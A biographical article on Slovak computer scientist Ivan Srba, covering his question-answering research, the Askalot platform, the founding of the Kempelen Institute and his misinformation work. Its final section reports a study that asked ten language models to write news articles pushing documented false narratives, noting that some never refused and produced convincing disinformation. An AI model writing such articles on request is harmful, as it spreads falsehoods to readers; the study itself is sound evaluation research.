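# Ivan Srba: from the Slovak University of Technology to the Kempelen Institute

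## Studies in Bratislava and research on question-and-answer communities

Ivan Srba is a Slovak computer scientist who studies online communities, misinformation and social media algorithms. At the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava, he won a prize for his master's thesis in 2012 and completed a doctorate on question-and-answer websites in 2016. He later moved to the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), also in Bratislava. His KInIT profile lists a best paper award in 2021 at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, and a research visit to the University of Sheffield in 2023. That year he was also a finalist for the ESET Science Award in the category for scientists in Slovakia under 35. He is now principal investigator of AI-Auditology, a project on auditing social media algorithms. By April 2026 he had co-authored more than 60 publications, which had been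 cited over 1,800 times in total.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, regardless of the spreader's intent. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can then write and classify text. A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos or questions, a user sees. An algorithmic audit tests a running system from outside by giving it inputs and recording how it responds.

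### The doctorate

Srba wrote his thesis at the university's Faculty of Informatics and Information Technologies (FIIT STU) under Professor Mária Bieliková, who co-wrote most of the papers below. She led the PeWe research group, to which Srba belonged and which often worked on educational software. *ALEF* (Bieliková, Šimko and colleagues, 2014), which has eight authors including Srba, describes a platform for adaptive collaborative learning. Srba and Bieliková also wrote a 2015 article on forming study groups dynamically. It is listed in the Slovak grant record *Virtuálne softvérové laboratórium pre kolaboratívne riešenie úloh pri vzdelávaní*, for a project on a virtual laboratory in which students solve tasks together. Question-and-answer sites were a natural next step, since their users teach each other by answering questions.

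The thesis, *Promoting Sustainability and Transferability of Community Question Answering* (2016), addresses the two problems named in its title. Sustainability means keeping a large public site healthy as it grows, which Srba and Bieliková studied on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Transferability means making the same idea work elsewhere, which they tried at a university.

According to KInIT, Srba received the rector's award for the best master's student for 2010/11 and 2011/12, the dean's award for the best master's thesis in November 2012, and the rector's award for the best doctoral student for each academic year from 2012/13 to 2014/15. In September 2016 he received another rector's award, for his results over the whole doctorate. In December 2016 Junior Chamber International – Slovakia named him Student Person of the Academic Year 2015/16 in informatics, mathematics and physics.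 In November 2019, while still at the university, he received the Tatra banka Foundation's award for supervising the best master's thesis, and he was a member of PeWe when the university honoured it as an "excellence team" in 2020.

### Community question answering and the 2016 survey

On community question answering (CQA) websites, users post questions for other users to answer. Yahoo! Answers took questions on any subject, while Stack Overflow is limited to programming. Srba and Bieliková (2016), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Approaches for Community Question Answering*, divide the life of a question into four phases. First, a user writes a title and a description and chooses a topic. Other users then propose answers, and everyone can vote on them. Next, the asker closes the question by choosing the best answer; if the asker never does, some sites choose one based on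 the votes. Finally, the question goes into an archive, where later visitors can find it without asking again.

People usually turn to a community question answering (CQA) site after a web search has failed. A search engine looks for existing pages, and the user has to reduce the problem to keywords. On a CQA site, the asker can describe the problem and its context in full sentences, and the answer can draw on what somebody knows but has never written down. CQA sites are also structured differently from discussion forums, where threads can wander off topic. Each CQA page consists of one question with competing answers that readers rank, and users can follow each other's activity through their profiles.

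For the survey, Srba and Bieliková searched four digital libraries (ACM, IEEE, Springer and ScienceDirect), selected the relevant results by hand and added papers from the reference lists. They ended up with 265 articles published between 2005 and 2014. They left out services staffed by a small panel of experts, questions people ask their friends on social networks, and automatic question answering by software. They kept sites such as Quora, where users can also edit each other's posts.

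Part of the job was clearing up vocabulary. Papers on "question routing", "answerer recommendation" and "expert finding" were often about one and the same task, namely getting a new question in front of somebody who can answer it. The classification has three levels. The top level separates papers by what kind of work they do, the next by subject (the quality of a question, say, or the expertise of a user), and the lowest by the type of problem: assessing something as it is now, predicting how it will turn out, or ranking several items. The top level came out like this:

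| Kind of work | Articles | Largest subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory studies of how people use the sites | 55 | users (22), whole systems (21) |
| Modelling of content and users | 91 | question quality (24), answer quality (23), user expertise (16) |
| Adaptive support for askers and answerers | 90 | finding already answered questions (45), question routing (33) |

Modelling papers typically use ordinary machine learning. To predict which answer the asker will choose, for example, researchers describe each answer by features such as its length, votes, overlap with the question and author's past record, then train a classifier on old questions where the choice is known. Routing methods typically compare a new question with those each user has answered before and send it to the users who have answered the most similar ones.

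Only one of the 90 articles on adaptive support dealt with users' motivation to take part. In *Design of CQA Systems for Flexible and Scalable Deployment and Evaluation*, a companion paper on software design, Srba and Bieliková report that researchers had tested only 3 of the survey's 169 approaches on a live site; the rest relied on recorded data. Much of that data came from Stack Overflow because its owner regularly published the whole dataset under an open licence, whereas anyone who wanted to study Quora had to collect the pages one by one.

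### The Stack Overflow study

Srba and Bieliková used the same open data to study whether Stack Overflow, the best-known CQA site, was in trouble. Their case study, *Why is Stack Overflow Failing?* (2016), appeared in the magazine *IEEE Software*. The site seemed to be working well at the time. When the paper came out, Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that 92 percent of questions on expert topics got an answer, with a median wait of 11 minutes.

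The share of questions that ended up deleted or unanswered rose from about 22 percent in 2011 to nearly 40 percent in 2014. Over the same period, the proportion of active users, meaning those who posted on average at least one question and one answer a month, fell from 15 to 5 percent.

To explain this, the two researchers first read what users were saying about the site, in blogs and in its own discussion section. The complaints centred on three groups. "Help vampires" want answers to their own questions and give nothing back. They have little reason to search the archive, since a new question gets a reply within minutes, so they fill the site with duplicates. "Noobs" ask trivial questions and show no interest in learning. "Reputation collectors" answer as many questions as they can, as fast as they can, because votes raise their score on the site and some employers had begun to look at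 that score. The paper contrasts these groups with "caretakers", experts who look for interesting questions and answer them well.

Srba and Bieliková then checked the complaints against the data, using votes to measure quality. The number of good questions had stayed about the same while the total kept growing, so experts had to look through more and more questions to find one worth answering.

The trend is clearer than its cause. Deletion is partly a moderators' decision, so stricter moderation would raise the failure rate even if the questions were no worse. Votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, and Srba and Bieliková's own survey cites research on how timing and position on the page bias them. The fall in active users may be less alarming than it sounds because, as Motherboard's writer pointed out, a site that works as a reference manual will attract many people who only read.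 The three groups are also established users' descriptions of other people. *From Asking to Answering* (2020), a later study of how Stack Overflow users come to post their first answer, presents the complaint about help vampires alongside one from newcomers, who said that the easy questions were gone and that fast answerers got to the rest first. The study still interprets the rise in unanswered, deleted and moderated questions as a sign of falling average quality, much as Srba and Bieliková had.

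Most support methods were "asker-oriented". They aimed to get every question answered quickly, which in practice meant directing it to the few people most likely to know the answer. Srba and Bieliková proposed designing for the answerer instead. Such a system would spare experts repeated versions of the same question and vary what they see. It would also spread easier questions across the whole community, including non-experts who could answer them. Motherboard found the proposals vaguer than the diagnosis, which is a fair criticism because the paper suggests a direction for later systems but does not test one.

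Chatbots have since taken over much of the answering. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German report based on the site's public database, counts 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 207,169 in the peak month of March 2014. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors over 17 months, in which Kenny Ching found that high-reputation users were also withdrawing, at an increasing rate.

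### Askalot

The group built its own system, Askalot, to bring community question answering (CQA) to a university. Existing educational systems were either open to pupils anywhere, like Brainly, or limited to the students of a single course, like Piazza. Askalot covered a whole faculty, so a second-year student could answer a first-year student's question, and anyone could ask the study department about organisational matters.

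Like Stack Overflow, the platform has questions, answers, votes and a best answer. It adds features for teaching, such as highlighting teachers' posts and letting teachers assess the quality of content, and features for the institution, such as categories that mirror the list of courses and the option to follow classmates or teachers. Students can add their own tags to the official categories. A category can stop accepting new questions but stay readable from one academic year to the next, so each year's students can read the previous year's answers.

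According to his KInIT profile, Srba was responsible for developing Askalot, though students did much of the building. A team called naRuby wrote the first version as a team project in 2013/14, according to *Askalot2edX*, the website of a later student team called AskEd. AskEd consisted of six master's students (Martin Černák, Ladislav Gallay, Eva Hnilicová, Adrián Huňa, Filip Jandura and Tibor Žuffa), with Srba as mentor. Thesis work also went into the system. Huňa had written a bachelor's thesis on user reputation under Srba and built his method into Askalot. He also worked with Peter Babinec, another of Srba's bachelor's students, on suggesting tags to students as they write a question.

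AskEd's task came out of a conversation at a workshop of the 2015 CSCW conference, where Srba was presenting Askalot. There he met Joseph Jay Williams of Harvard University, and they agreed that Askalot could replace the discussion tool on edX, the online course platform that Harvard and MIT had founded in 2012. The first version of Askalot was too closely tailored to one faculty to be used on edX, so the team split it into a common core and two add-on modules, one for universities and one for online courses. The team also used a standard interface that lets a learning platform send student data to Askalot and receive grades back.

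Srba and Bieliková also turned Askalot into a test bench, which addressed the shortage of live tests they had found in the survey. Every action in the system, such as a new question or a vote, produces an event, and any research method can subscribe to the events it needs. For tests on old data, the software converts a Stack Exchange archive into the same kind of events and replays them in chronological order, setting its clock to the time of each one. Researchers can then run the same method on live users without rewriting it. The reputation method was tested first on three Stack Exchange datasets of 10,000 to 20,000 questions each and then, from May 2015, on the students in Bratislava.

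Besides edX, Askalot ran at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia and the University of Lugano in Switzerland. Srba, Savić and colleagues (2019), in *Employing Community Question Answering for Online Discussions in University Courses*, give these totals:

| | Bratislava (FIIT STU) | Novi Sad | Lugano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | 51 | 1 | 3 |
| Users | 1,960 | 89 | 77 |
| Questions | 1,176 | 7 | 71 |
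| Answers | 1,553 | 23 | 70 |
| Comments | 1,609 | 9 | 16 |
| Votes | 9,042 | 52 | 35 |
| Question views | 255,351 | 1,357 | 1,675 |

The Bratislava figures cover five academic years, in which the system had fewer questions than users. But students opened each question about 217 times on average, so many more of them were reading than writing. In Novi Sad, the system was little used. It ran for one semester in one data structures course, alongside the course's Moodle page, and its 89 registered users asked only seven questions, even though activity earned extra course points. Lugano had fewer users and no more than three courses, but its users asked ten times as many questions.

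Logs of this kind reveal little about what the silent majority thinks, so Srba and colleagues sent a questionnaire to students at all three universities, and 182 computer science students replied. It asked about their habits in online communication and group study, the idea of CQA in university teaching, particular features, and Askalot's interface. The researchers compared the answers of active and passive students, and of students in small and large deployments, using non-parametric tests, which do not assume that the answers follow a bell curve. They found significant differences in both comparisons and drew up 12 characteristics to help a teacher judge whether such a system suits a given course. The sample limits how far these findings generalize. The three universities had 2,126 registered users in total, using Askalot was voluntary, and computer science students already know the format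 from Stack Overflow.

### Routing questions in an online course

Question routing is harder in a course than on the open web. The usual methods look for people who have answered similar questions before, but at the start of a course nobody has answered any. These methods also tend to rely on a few experts, whereas in a course every student is supposed to learn by explaining. A question sent to a student who cannot answer it helps neither that student nor the one who asked. Srba, Bieliková and Marek Grznár, whose master's thesis Srba supervised, had already worked on addressing the lack of earlier answers by using data from outside the question-and-answer process.

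Jakub Macina continued work on the problem in another master's thesis under Srba, which became the paper *Educational Question Routing in Online Student Communities*. Macina, writing as dmacjam in *Paper accepted at RecSys 2017*, describes the experiment as a joint effort with Harvard that ran the recommender inside Askalot during an edX course, where more than 4,600 students from 147 countries used the tool.

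For each new question, the method estimated how willing a student would be to answer it and whether the student knew enough to do so. It based these estimates on the student's other activity in the course as well as on earlier questions and answers, and it limited workload so that the keenest students did not receive too many requests. Macina and colleagues tested the method in an A/B experiment, in which different groups of users get different versions of a system at the same time. The baseline was a routing method of the type designed for ordinary CQA sites, also with a workload limit added, so the limit alone cannot account for the difference between the groups. Their own method chose answerers more accurately, kept more of the students active and raised the average number of contributions per student. These gains in participation do not show whether the students also learned more. Almost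 none of the researchers covered by the survey had run a live test of this kind, and the experiment also put into practice the Stack Overflow paper's advice to draw on the whole community.

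## The turn to online misinformation and the move to the Kempelen Institute

Srba traces his change of subject to the question-and-answer tools he had worked on at the university. Some students were using them to ask about topics they were supposed to research themselves for their theses. He told the ESET Science Award that this "launched my interest in anti-social behaviour online", and that he moved from there to studying disinformation.

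Srba turned to online misinformation before KInIT existed. KInIT lists a selection of the student theses he supervised, and those from 2017 are still about suggesting tags and routing questions. In 2019, Peter Mačinec defended a bachelor's thesis on detecting fake news with machine learning. That year Srba also attended a seminar called "Cybersafety Threats – from Deception to Aggression" at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and he and six colleagues presented Monant, a platform for monitoring, detecting and mitigating "antisocial behaviour" on the web. Veronika Žatková followed in 2020 with a master's thesis on health-related fake news, and Matej Čief in 2021 with one on detecting antisocial behaviour.

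Others around him had noticed the subject earlier. Jakub Šimko, who studied and worked at the same university, recalls in KInIT's *Meet Jakub Šimko* that he and his colleagues saw false information as a promising topic around 2014, when few people took it seriously.

### The dispute at the faculty

On 9 January 2020 Ivan Kotuliak, the dean of FIIT STU, dismissed his predecessor, Bieliková, with immediate effect. According to The Slovak Spectator's *Former dean who was fired*, he cited anonymous reports that raised suspicions about taxes during her time as dean. More than 1,500 people signed a petition in her support within 24 hours. In *Tlačové vyhlásenie*, Marusincova (2020) reported for the faculty that Kotuliak had agreed to withdraw the dismissal five days after issuing it, while the university's controller continued to examine the complaint.

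Bieliková did not go back. In a statement to Slovak public radio that accompanies McCormick's *A faculty in crisis at the Slovak University of Technology*, she said she knew of no malpractice within her control and that every audit had been positive. She also said the dean had announced in the media that he would fire her again, and had refused to include in her new contract a guarantee of an independent investigation. She concluded that it would be very hard to repair the faculty from the inside.

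By then the dispute involved much of the staff. Thirty-one employees called on Kotuliak to resign, and some of Bieliková's colleagues went on strike until the pandemic interrupted them. The Slovak Spectator's *Academic staff to leave FIIT STU over its dean's actions* (2020) reported that 26 academics announced in an open letter on 23 June that they were leaving. They accused Kotuliak of acting unfairly. According to Šimkovičová's *Top Slovak Faculty in staff crisis* (2020), one of the disputes concerned the many new employees he had hired before elections to the faculty's academic senate, in which they could vote.

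The two sides counted the losses differently. McCormick reports that the faculty lost two-thirds of its academic staff, eight through dismissal and 18 through resignation. In July, after the university senate had left Kotuliak in office, FIIT STU (2020) stated that 29 fixed-term contracts had expired at the end of June. It said 14 of those employees had stayed and 15 had left, seven of them by their own choice. Timing may explain part of the gap, since some of the resignations took effect only on 31 August, according to TASR's *Slovensko.Digital Calls on Education Minister to Intervene at FIIT STU* (2020).

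### A private institute

Bieliková wrote the first one-page plan for a new institute in early July 2020 with Andrej Danko, a former colleague who lives in the United States. In KInIT's *Meet Mária Bieliková* (2025) she gives two reasons for building it outside the university. She had found that some problems "cannot be solved from the inside", and she had seen that countries with strong innovation have independent institutes alongside their universities.

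Five Slovak companies funded the Kempelen Institute (KInIT): the security software maker ESET, Tatra banka, the biometrics company Innovatrics, the software house Softec and the communications agency Seesame. According to Innovatrics' *Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, an International Private Research Lab*, former FIIT professors created the institute. KInIT says it was founded on 9 September 2020 with 28 people.

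KInIT is a non-profit association whose members are organisations. In 2020 all its funding came from the private sector. In 2021 paid research for companies brought in about 8 percent of its income, and a one-off grant from the education ministry about 7 percent (Bieliková and Kompan, 2022, *Kempelenov inštitút ako urýchľovač inovácií výskumného ekosystému*). By its fifth anniversary in 2025, KInIT had more than 120 people and drew two-thirds of its revenue from grants and work with businesses. The founding companies still have a say in how it is run. ESET's chief executive chairs the board of trustees, which also includes managers from Tatra banka, Innovatrics and Softec. ESET's foundation runs the ESET Science Award, for which Srba was a finalist.

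Srba was at KInIT by the autumn of 2020. According to Šimko, Srba spent an intense month working with him, Bieliková, Michal Kompan and Róbert Móro on the institute's first European grant application, for the disinformation observatory CEDMO. KInIT's profile of Srba gives no exact starting date. Neither the profile nor his interviews with the ESET Science Award and The Slovak Spectator explain why he left the university, and he did not necessarily share the group's complaints about the faculty.

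### How Monant matches articles to claims

Monant moved with the group. Its main published product is a collection of medical articles, which Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) describe in *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset*. Professional fact-checkers examine a claim once, but websites keep repeating it, and nobody has time to find every copy by hand. The dataset is meant for training and testing software that finds these copies.

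Monant first collects articles using "data providers", programs that each read one kind of source, such as a WordPress site or a news feed. "Monitors" control which of these programs run, and how often. The team took lists of reliable and unreliable health sites from services such as Media Bias/Fact Check and added other sites that these often linked to. The resulting list had 207 English-language sources, of which 22 were rated reliable (the World Health Organization's site, for example), 48 were rated unreliable, and the rest were unrated.

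The second step is to collect claims that have already been fact-checked. The team took them from seven fact-checking sites, including Snopes and Full Fact, and from a published list of unproven cancer treatments. Since each site has its own ratings, the team converted them to a common scale: false, mostly false, mixture, mostly true, true and unknown. About 58 percent of the claims are "unknown", mostly because they come from MetaFact, which publishes a verdict only once enough experts have voted.

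| Part of the dataset | Size |
|---|---|
| Medical articles and blog posts, 1998 to February 2022 | about 317,000 |
| Fact-checked medical claims | about 3,500 |
| Article–claim pairs with labels from people | 573 |
| Article–claim pairs that software judged to match | about 51,000 |

The next task was to decide whether a given claim appears in a given article. The collection allows more than a billion claim-article pairs, nearly all of them irrelevant, so software first picked out likely ones. An annotator then read the article and chose "present", "suggestive", "not present" or "can't tell". If the claim was there, the annotator also recorded whether the article supported it, contradicted it or was neutral. A label counted only when at least two people agreed. The 28 annotators found the claim in the article for 323 of the 573 pairs, and 309 of those also received a stance label: 203 supporting,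 86 contradicting and 20 neutral.

Suppose an article tells stories of people who fell ill after a flu shot but doesn't state the claim that flu vaccines do not work. For that claim, the right label is "suggestive" and the stance is "supporting". If fact-checkers have rated the claim false, the pair counts as false. An article that contradicted the same claim would form a true pair. The verdict applies only to the pair, because the rest of the article may be accurate.

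To go beyond 573 pairs, the team automated both judgements. To detect whether an article contains a claim, the software breaks the claim into single words and phrases of two or three words, giving more weight to those that are rare in the collection. When a sentence in the article contains all the words of a phrase, the software multiplies the phrase's weight by a measure of how close the whole sentence is in meaning to the claim. It divides the sum of these products by the total weight of all the phrases. It does this separately for each phrase length and averages the three results. A score above 0.45 counts as a match.

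On the human-labelled pairs, 91 percent of the matches the software reported were correct, but it found only 45 percent of the pairs that contained the claim. Its typical mistake was to overlook part of a claim. For "Omega-3 fatty acids decrease triglycerides" (a type of fat in the blood), for example, it returned articles about other effects of omega-3. The 91 percent may overstate how accurate the method is on the whole collection, because more than half of the test pairs contained the claim, a far higher share than in the collection.

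To determine an article's stance on a claim, the software takes the three sentences most similar to the claim, along with the sentence before and after each, and passes them to a neural network. The team trained the network first on about 20,000 examples from an older public dataset and then on 210 of its own. The network was right on 73 percent of 99 newer pairs of claims and articles, against 63 percent without the older data. Always answering "supporting" would have scored slightly higher, since 74 of the 99 articles supported the claim. In cross-validation on the 210 earlier pairs, however, the network reached 74 percent, while always answering "supporting" would have scored only 61 percent.

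Srba and colleagues then ran both programs over the whole collection. The programs labelled 22 percent of the matches from unreliable sites as false and 17 percent as true. For reliable sites, the figures were 17 and 20 percent. Many other datasets label an article true or false according to its publisher's reputation, which seems a poor method given these results. But both programs make mistakes, so the small difference between the two groups of sites is uncertain.

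### Learning from few labels

Twenty-eight people had labelled 573 pairs out of more than a billion. The team expected labelled data to remain scarce and planned more work on methods that need little of it. Srba told Beňo (2024), in *Slovak team develops world's largest fact-checking database in battle against disinformation*, that there would never be as much data in Slovak as in English, so the group tests whether models trained on other languages work in Slovak.

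Srba and Bieliková took on two doctoral students in this area, Branislav Pecher in 2021 and Róbert Belanec in 2023. KInIT set up its doctoral programme with Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, where Pecher was enrolled. He co-authored the dataset paper and is now a researcher at the institute.

Much of Pecher's work deals with how chance affects a model's performance. A model that learns from a few dozen examples may do well or badly depending on which examples it gets and in what order, so a single test run can mislead. In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data to the Effects of Randomness*, Pecher, Srba and Bieliková (2024) varied one such factor at a time while controlling for the others. They found that earlier studies had sometimes attributed these effects to the wrong factor. For instance, the order of the examples in a prompt did not consistently matter,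 and its effect depended on choices such as the prompt's format and the number of categories.

The same three researchers then studied when labels are worth collecting. To classify texts, one can use a general large language model as it is or train a smaller model on labelled examples. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bieliková, 2025) tested both approaches using eight language models on eight tasks. On average, the small models needed about 100 labelled examples to match the general models' performance. Accounting for variation between runs raised that number by 100 to 200 percent, to roughly 200 to 300.

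A small team of annotators could label that many examples in a few days, so a specialised model is a realistic option for a fact-checking organisation. The number varied widely between tasks, though, and those with only two categories needed considerably more examples than the average. The break-even point also depends on which general models are compared, and these have improved quickly since the study. Larger models did not consistently do better in the study, so a larger model would not necessarily change the break-even point.

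A large model can also supply the training examples. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had a large model write artificial examples in 11 languages for four tasks. Small models trained on even modest amounts of this material outperformed the large model, particularly in languages with little data. Belanec works on the computing resources that training requires. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods that adjust only a small part of a large model, using 27 datasets and a score that takes speed and memory use into account.

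### Collaborators and publications

Móro and Šimko have worked with Srba since the first version of Monant. Móro took his doctorate at the same university in 2017 and taught there until 2020, according to IDSF's *Speaker Profile*. He started out in user modelling, which means inferring people's interests and habits from what they do online. With Srba he has studied how mainstream and partisan news sites in Central Europe link to each other, how to find existing fact-checks in other languages and how to detect machine-generated text. Šimko, a co-founder of KInIT, worked with Srba on the institute's first audit of YouTube and on using language models to produce extra training examples.

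The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists 21 papers by Srba from 2023 to 2026. Bieliková co-wrote 13 of them, Móro and Pecher ten each, and Šimko nine. The archive leaves out work from other fields, including the Monant dataset and the YouTube audit.

In March 2024, Srba's KInIT profile listed more than 35 publications, over 850 citations and an h-index of 16, meaning that 16 of his papers had at least 16 citations each. By April 2026, the profile listed roughly twice as many citations and an h-index of 26.

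## European projects and disinformation written by language models

The team had written KInIT's first European grant application for the CEDMO observatory, which led to three more EU-funded projects on disinformation. KInIT lists Srba as an executive board member of CEDMO, vera.ai and AI-CODE, and he worked on VIGILANT as a researcher.

| Project | Dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| CEDMO | from October 2021; first phase planned for 30 months | a hub against disinformation for the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia |
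| vera.ai | September 2022 to autumn 2025 | AI tools that help journalists and fact-checkers verify text, images, audio and video |
| VIGILANT | late 2022 to late 2025 | a platform for police who investigate crimes linked to disinformation |
| AI-CODE | December 2023 to November 2026 | AI services that help media professionals produce trustworthy content and work on newer social networks |

KInIT (2021) announced that CEDMO was one of eight consortia to receive funding, out of more than 30 that applied. According to KInIT's *CEDMO*, Charles University in Prague leads the consortium. Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the Czech site Demagog.cz check facts, while KInIT and the Czech Technical University develop software to speed up fact-checking. The consortium has since grown from eight organisations to 13. *CEDMO* lists four tools from the first phase: one picks out news worth checking, another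 extracts individual claims, a third shows whether somebody has already checked the same report, and the last finds articles with relevant evidence.

In vera.ai, KInIT worked on texts in many languages, especially languages with little data, and on identifying disinformation campaigns. According to KInIT, Bieliková and Srba attended the first meeting of the 14 partners in Greece in September 2022. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, one of the partners, stressed in DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* that vera.ai was a research project and that not everything in it would become a finished product.

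VIGILANT had a budget of €4 million and 17 partners, according to ADAPT Centre's *VIGILANT celebrates one year of the project* (2023). Many European police forces had no specialised software for disinformation, and some used products designed for companies to track what people write about their brands. KInIT's *VIGILANT* lists the institute's tasks as collecting and preparing content, detecting disinformation automatically and contributing to an ethical framework for using such technology in criminal investigations.

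AI-CODE studies networks such as Mastodon, whose servers are run separately, so no single company moderates them. Its first-year report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, describes plans for six services and early research on detecting machine-generated content, finding claims worth checking and classifying text in languages with little data. KInIT's researchers published on all three subjects in those years. When Universidad Politécnica de Madrid hosted the partners in May 2026, six months before the project was due to end, they were still discussing how to integrate the technology.

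### Searching for existing fact-checks

False stories often reach other countries before their refutations do, so fact-checkers may repeat work that colleagues abroad have already done. In *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022), a study of European fact-checkers' needs, KInIT's researchers pointed out that the available data for building a search tool was limited and mostly in English. They collected their own data and used it to build a tool. Srba told the ESET Science Award in 2023 that a fact-checker can enter a Slovak Facebook post and see how colleagues abroad rated the same claim and which sources they used.

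*Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset, MultiClaim, and the matching method. The dataset has 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages from 142 organisations, and 28,092 posts in 27 languages from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Fact-checkers had linked the posts to the fact-checks, either in the published article or through Facebook and Instagram warning labels. This gave 31,305 pairs, including 4,212 in which the post and the fact-check are in different languages.

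Monant had matched claims with articles partly by shared phrases. For MultiClaim, the team mainly used text embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts every fact-checked claim and the post, including any words it can read in the attached images, then ranks the claims by how close their numbers are to the post's. For comparison, the researchers also tried BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share.

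They counted a search as successful if the linked fact-check appeared among the first ten results. Without any training on MultiClaim, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Post and fact-check in the same language | In different languages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, original texts | 62% | 6% |
| Multilingual model (MPNet), original texts | 70% | 21% |
| BM25, texts machine-translated into English | 78% | 39% |
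| English model (GTR-T5-Large), translated texts | 83% | 56% |

Translating everything into English first worked much better than using a multilingual model. The same-language test was also easier, because the software searched only fact-checks in the post's own language. Training on MultiClaim narrowed the gap between the two models. On the cross-language pairs set aside for testing, the multilingual model rose from 23 to 42 percent and the English model from 55 to 59 percent.

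These figures understate how useful the results are. Many posts match several fact-checks, but the dataset usually records only one. Three of the researchers went through 3,390 results for 87 posts and found 719 valid matches, of which the dataset contained 96. By their count, the untrained English model found at least one valid fact-check for 93 percent of the posts, compared with 70 percent when only the dataset's pairs are counted. The software remains weaker on posts whose false claim is in a picture. In a random sample of 100 pairs, 13 made sense only with the image or video.

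Srba later helped organise a competition on the same problem at SemEval, an annual event where research teams work on shared language-processing tasks. Thirty-one teams submitted systems for the final test. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 7* that translation into English was still effective, but that multilingual models working on the original texts now gave comparable results. One entry, *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), reached 92 percent accuracy within one language and 85 percent across languages. The test data differed from that of 2023, so comparing the two sets of figures gives only a rough measure of progress.

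### Persuasion techniques and credibility signals

When nobody has checked a claim yet, a search will not help, but software can still look for other warning signs, such as rhetorical tricks in the text. One task at SemEval 2023 was to label 23 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to fear, in texts in nine languages. A passage could contain several techniques. Srba supervised KInIT's team, which came first in six languages and second, third and fourth in the other three.

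In *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, Hromadka, Smolen and colleagues (2023) describe a fairly simple system. They took XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and trained it further on all the competition's examples together, so that languages with few examples could benefit from the rest. They then adjusted the confidence threshold for assigning a label, separately for languages in the training data and for "surprise" languages absent from it.

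The winning system still made many mistakes. Its F1 score was 36 to 55 percent for languages in the training data and 26 to 45 percent for the surprise languages. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of actual techniques that the system finds, so a score of 50 percent could mean that half its labels were right and that it found half the techniques present.

Persuasion techniques are one kind of "credibility signal", a small piece of evidence about whether a text deserves trust. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 papers on detecting such signals. Four of the 13 authors worked at the University of Sheffield, a vera.ai partner, and others at AFP and Deutsche Welle. Srba had visited Sheffield for research in 2023, funded by the Transnational Access scheme of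 SoBigData++, a European research infrastructure project.

The survey contrasts credibility assessment with ordinary fake news detection, in which a classifier gives a text a single verdict. Such classifiers often do badly on new topics and cannot explain their decisions. In credibility assessment, software first detects separate signals and then combines them into a score. A reader can inspect the signals and disagree with the score. The survey sorts the signals into nine categories and examines three in depth: factuality, subjectivity and bias; persuasion techniques and logical fallacies; and claims and their truth. It found that few researchers had tried to detect signals from several categories together.

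In 2023 Srba told the ESET Science Award that the team was developing a tool of this kind. Fact-checkers could use its analysis to decide whether a text was worth examining, and journalists could use it to avoid poor sources. These modest uses seem appropriate given the persuasion detector's error rate, because errors in the individual detectors carry over into the combined score.

### The 2023 test of ten language models

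By 2023 many researchers had warned that LLMs could mass-produce disinformation, but few had measured how readily the models would do it. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak et al., 2023) tested ten of them. Srba was one of the paper's six authors, all from KInIT, and it appeared at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

The team chose 20 false narratives that professional fact-checkers had documented, four in each of five categories: COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, health, US elections and regional stories. They asked every model for six news articles on each narrative, three from its title alone and three from the title and a paragraph of background. This produced 1,200 English texts.

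Two members of the research team rated each of the 840 texts from the first seven models, answering six questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Two questions were about whether the text was coherent and whether it looked like a news article. Two were about its stance on the narrative. A text scored 5 for agreement if it supported the narrative throughout and 1 if it did not support it at all. The last two were about new arguments for and against the narrative. The researchers averaged the two readers' scores and called a text "dangerous" if its averages for coherence, news style, agreement and new supporting arguments were all above 3.

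The models differed widely:

- Falcon refused 35 of 120 requests and added a disclaimer to 11 more articles. It was the only one of the seven whose texts tended to disagree with the narratives.
- ChatGPT refused three times and added 12 disclaimers.
- Vicuna and GPT-3 Davinci never refused, and they wrote convincing articles with new arguments.

The larger versions of GPT-3 wrote better articles and supported the narratives more strongly than the smaller ones. The background paragraph also increased agreement with the narratives. Models were more likely to contradict well-known hoaxes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, than regional stories, which were probably less common in their training data. This matters for a small country like Slovakia, although all the texts were in English and none of the narratives was specifically Slovak.

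GPT-4 rated the output of three models added later, including its own. It rated Llama-2 about as safe as Falcon, but its ratings of individual texts were unreliable. For instance, it marked 52 of Falcon's articles as containing disclaimers, while people marked 11. Its ratings followed the general pattern of the human ones closely enough to compare models, but not to measure small differences between them.

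The team then tested whether detectors could distinguish the 1,200 texts from 73 false articles written by people. KInIT researchers and colleagues elsewhere had trained the best detector for an earlier benchmark. Given one machine-written and one human-written article, it would have ranked them correctly about 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for GPTZero, a commercial product. When the detectors had to give a yes-or-no answer, the best reached an F1 score of 0.82, averaged over the two kinds of text. But the researchers had set each detector's cut-off using the same texts, so they regard this score as a theoretical maximum.

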